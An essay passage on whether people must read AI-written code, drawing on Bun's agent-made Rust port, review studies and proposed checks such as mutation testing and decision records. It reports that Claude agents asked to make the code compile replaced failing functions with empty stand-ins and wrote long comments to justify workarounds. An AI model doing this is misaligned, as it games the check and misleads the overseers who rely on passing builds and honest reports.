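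Sumner read "a lot of the code", comparing the two versions side by side, and relied on other checks for the rest. Bun's tests are written in a third language, so they could run on both versions. On Linux, about 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner reports that the project skipped or deleted none of the tests, and he confirmed himself that they were running.

Two more copies of Claude reviewed each piece of translated code. They saw only the diff, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One found that code which had compiled and looked plausible would release a piece of memory while another part of the program was still using it, then release it again.

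Sumner also watched the agents and changed their instructions when they went wrong. When he asked them to make the program compile, they replaced some functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. They also began writing long comments to justify workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

By 8 July, less than two months after merging the new version, Sumner knew of 19 things that it had broken, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Two of them show what reading can and can't do:

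| What went wrong | Could a reader have caught it? |
|---|---|
| A step inside a check ran in every Zig build, but Rust removes that kind of check from released versions, so the step stopped running | Perhaps not, since the two lines look alike and the development version worked |
| An agent left a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048, so large projects ran out of room for file names | Probably, because a comment beside it described the value as a stand-in |

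Both passed the AI reviews and the tests. A person reading every line would probably have prevented some of the 19, but not all.

Outside evidence is mostly favourable. Prisma, which hosts applications that run on Bun, compared the old and new versions on two problems it had met in production. The old version kept using more memory until the test environment shut it down, while the new one stayed at about 118 megabytes. With the new version, database connections also recovered after a paused application restarted, where previously they had stopped working. Prisma still thinks the translated code needs human review. In July, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code, which is consistent with Sumner's statement that Claude Code had been running on the new Bun since June.

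The later fixes are harder to interpret because some may address faults from the old version. *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (kt3k, 2026), an unofficial changelog, counts 36 security problems that Bun's developers fixed in the week of the merge. Bun fixed 202 issues in version 1.4.1 in September. Sumner's team has also added fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. After 100 billion runs, this had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people review.

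The port is good evidence that a team can replace half a million lines without reading them all and keep the program working. It is much weaker evidence about new code, because the old program already settled almost every question about what the new one should do, which made the agent's job about as close to a compiler's as it gets. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* adds that such a project also needs an extremely thorough set of tests and an engineer who knows the code very well. An agent building the web shop's first reset page has no older page to copy and no existing tests.

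### Whether understanding and responsibility require reading

Liu published his warning two days after Sumner merged the Rust port, which only partly tests that warning. Sumner argues that anyone who understands the Zig code will understand the Rust code, because the agents kept its structure. If so, most of the team's understanding of the port comes from people who had written and read the original. Developers have no earlier version to rely on when a feature is new. The comprehension experiments support Liu on this point, since people generally knew less about code when AI had written more of it.

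However, they don't show that people have to read every line. A developer could learn how the reset page works by reading its main functions and skipping the styling, or by waiting to read the code until something breaks. Waiting is risky in an emergency, as Liu says, but it takes no time for the many pages that never break. Liu's argument is strongest for code where a failure would be urgent and hard to diagnose.

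A rule that requires human review can't ensure that reviewers read the code. One developer Newman and colleagues interviewed had suddenly lost the patience to "sit and read line by line". If reviewers feel like that and still have to approve every change, they will approve code they don't understand.

People can be legally responsible for software they haven't read. The web shop's owner, for example, may have to compensate customers after a leak even if she has never seen the code. But people also expect a responsible person to explain what happened and fix it, which requires knowing the code or being able to learn it quickly. Another reviewer in the same study recalled developers who explained their code by saying, "AI just did this and I left it like that." Under Osmani's rule, such a change would have a person's name on it, but that person could explain little about it.

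### What could replace line-by-line reading

Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, proposes that engineers set limits that a program can enforce. They might write a rule that only one part of a web shop may read customers' records, and have a tool reject any change that breaks it. The Rust compiler did something similar for Bun by rejecting code with certain memory errors. These limits apply to every change and don't depend on anyone paying attention, but they cover only what an engineer can state precisely in advance.

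Thoughtworks also recommends writing tests before the code and checking them with mutation testing, in which a tool adds small errors to a program to check whether any test fails. If the tool changed the reset page so that links never expired and every test still passed, the tests would be missing a check for expiry. Mutation testing can't reveal that the page needs a rule nobody thought of. Thoughtworks offers no data on how well its proposals work.

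Of these substitutes for reading the code, tests written by someone other than the agent have the best evidence. Bun's existing tests caught enough faults for the new version to work in production. In Wu and colleagues' security benchmark, hidden attacks exposed a flaw that an agent's own tests had missed. Neither case shows how many faults would remain in an ordinary project, where fewer tests exist before the agent starts.

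The evidence for using risk to decide which code to read comes mostly from developers' opinions. Developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues rated two strategies as most helpful: support for review from their organisation, and moving more of the checking to authors and tools before submission. Interviewees thought these strategies, along with directing reviewers' attention to what matters most, could free people for the important questions. Among respondents asked how they used AI for review, 25 per cent had it rank the changes within a pull request and 13 per cent had it rank pull requests. These findings don't measure how many faults the low-ranked changes contained.

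A team could estimate how many of the changes it marked as safe contain faults by having a reviewer read a random sample of them. If the reviewer read 100 and found no faults, the true rate would probably be below 3 per cent, assuming she missed nothing. If she missed a third of faults, the limit would be about 4.5 per cent.

Another proposal is to keep a record of the agent's decisions. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) gives the example of a web application where all database requests must go through one module. A user asks an agent to make the product catalogue faster. The agent sends requests directly to the database from another part of the application, and the tests pass. The diff shows only an added import and a database request, which look harmless. The record would contain the agent's plan to bypass the module for speed, and a program would compare that plan with the rule and flag the conflict.

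A reviewer who knew the rule could spot the same problem in the diff, and an automatic check on the code could catch it without any record of reasoning. Records would help more where the code doesn't show why the agent did something. However, a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced the code. The proposal has not been tested with users.

None of these methods keeps people familiar with the code, so Thoughtworks suggests that teams meet regularly to go through parts of the code that agents wrote, with the aim of understanding them rather than finding bugs. It has not tested this idea either. A team could test it by asking developers what particular functions are for before a meeting and again a month later.
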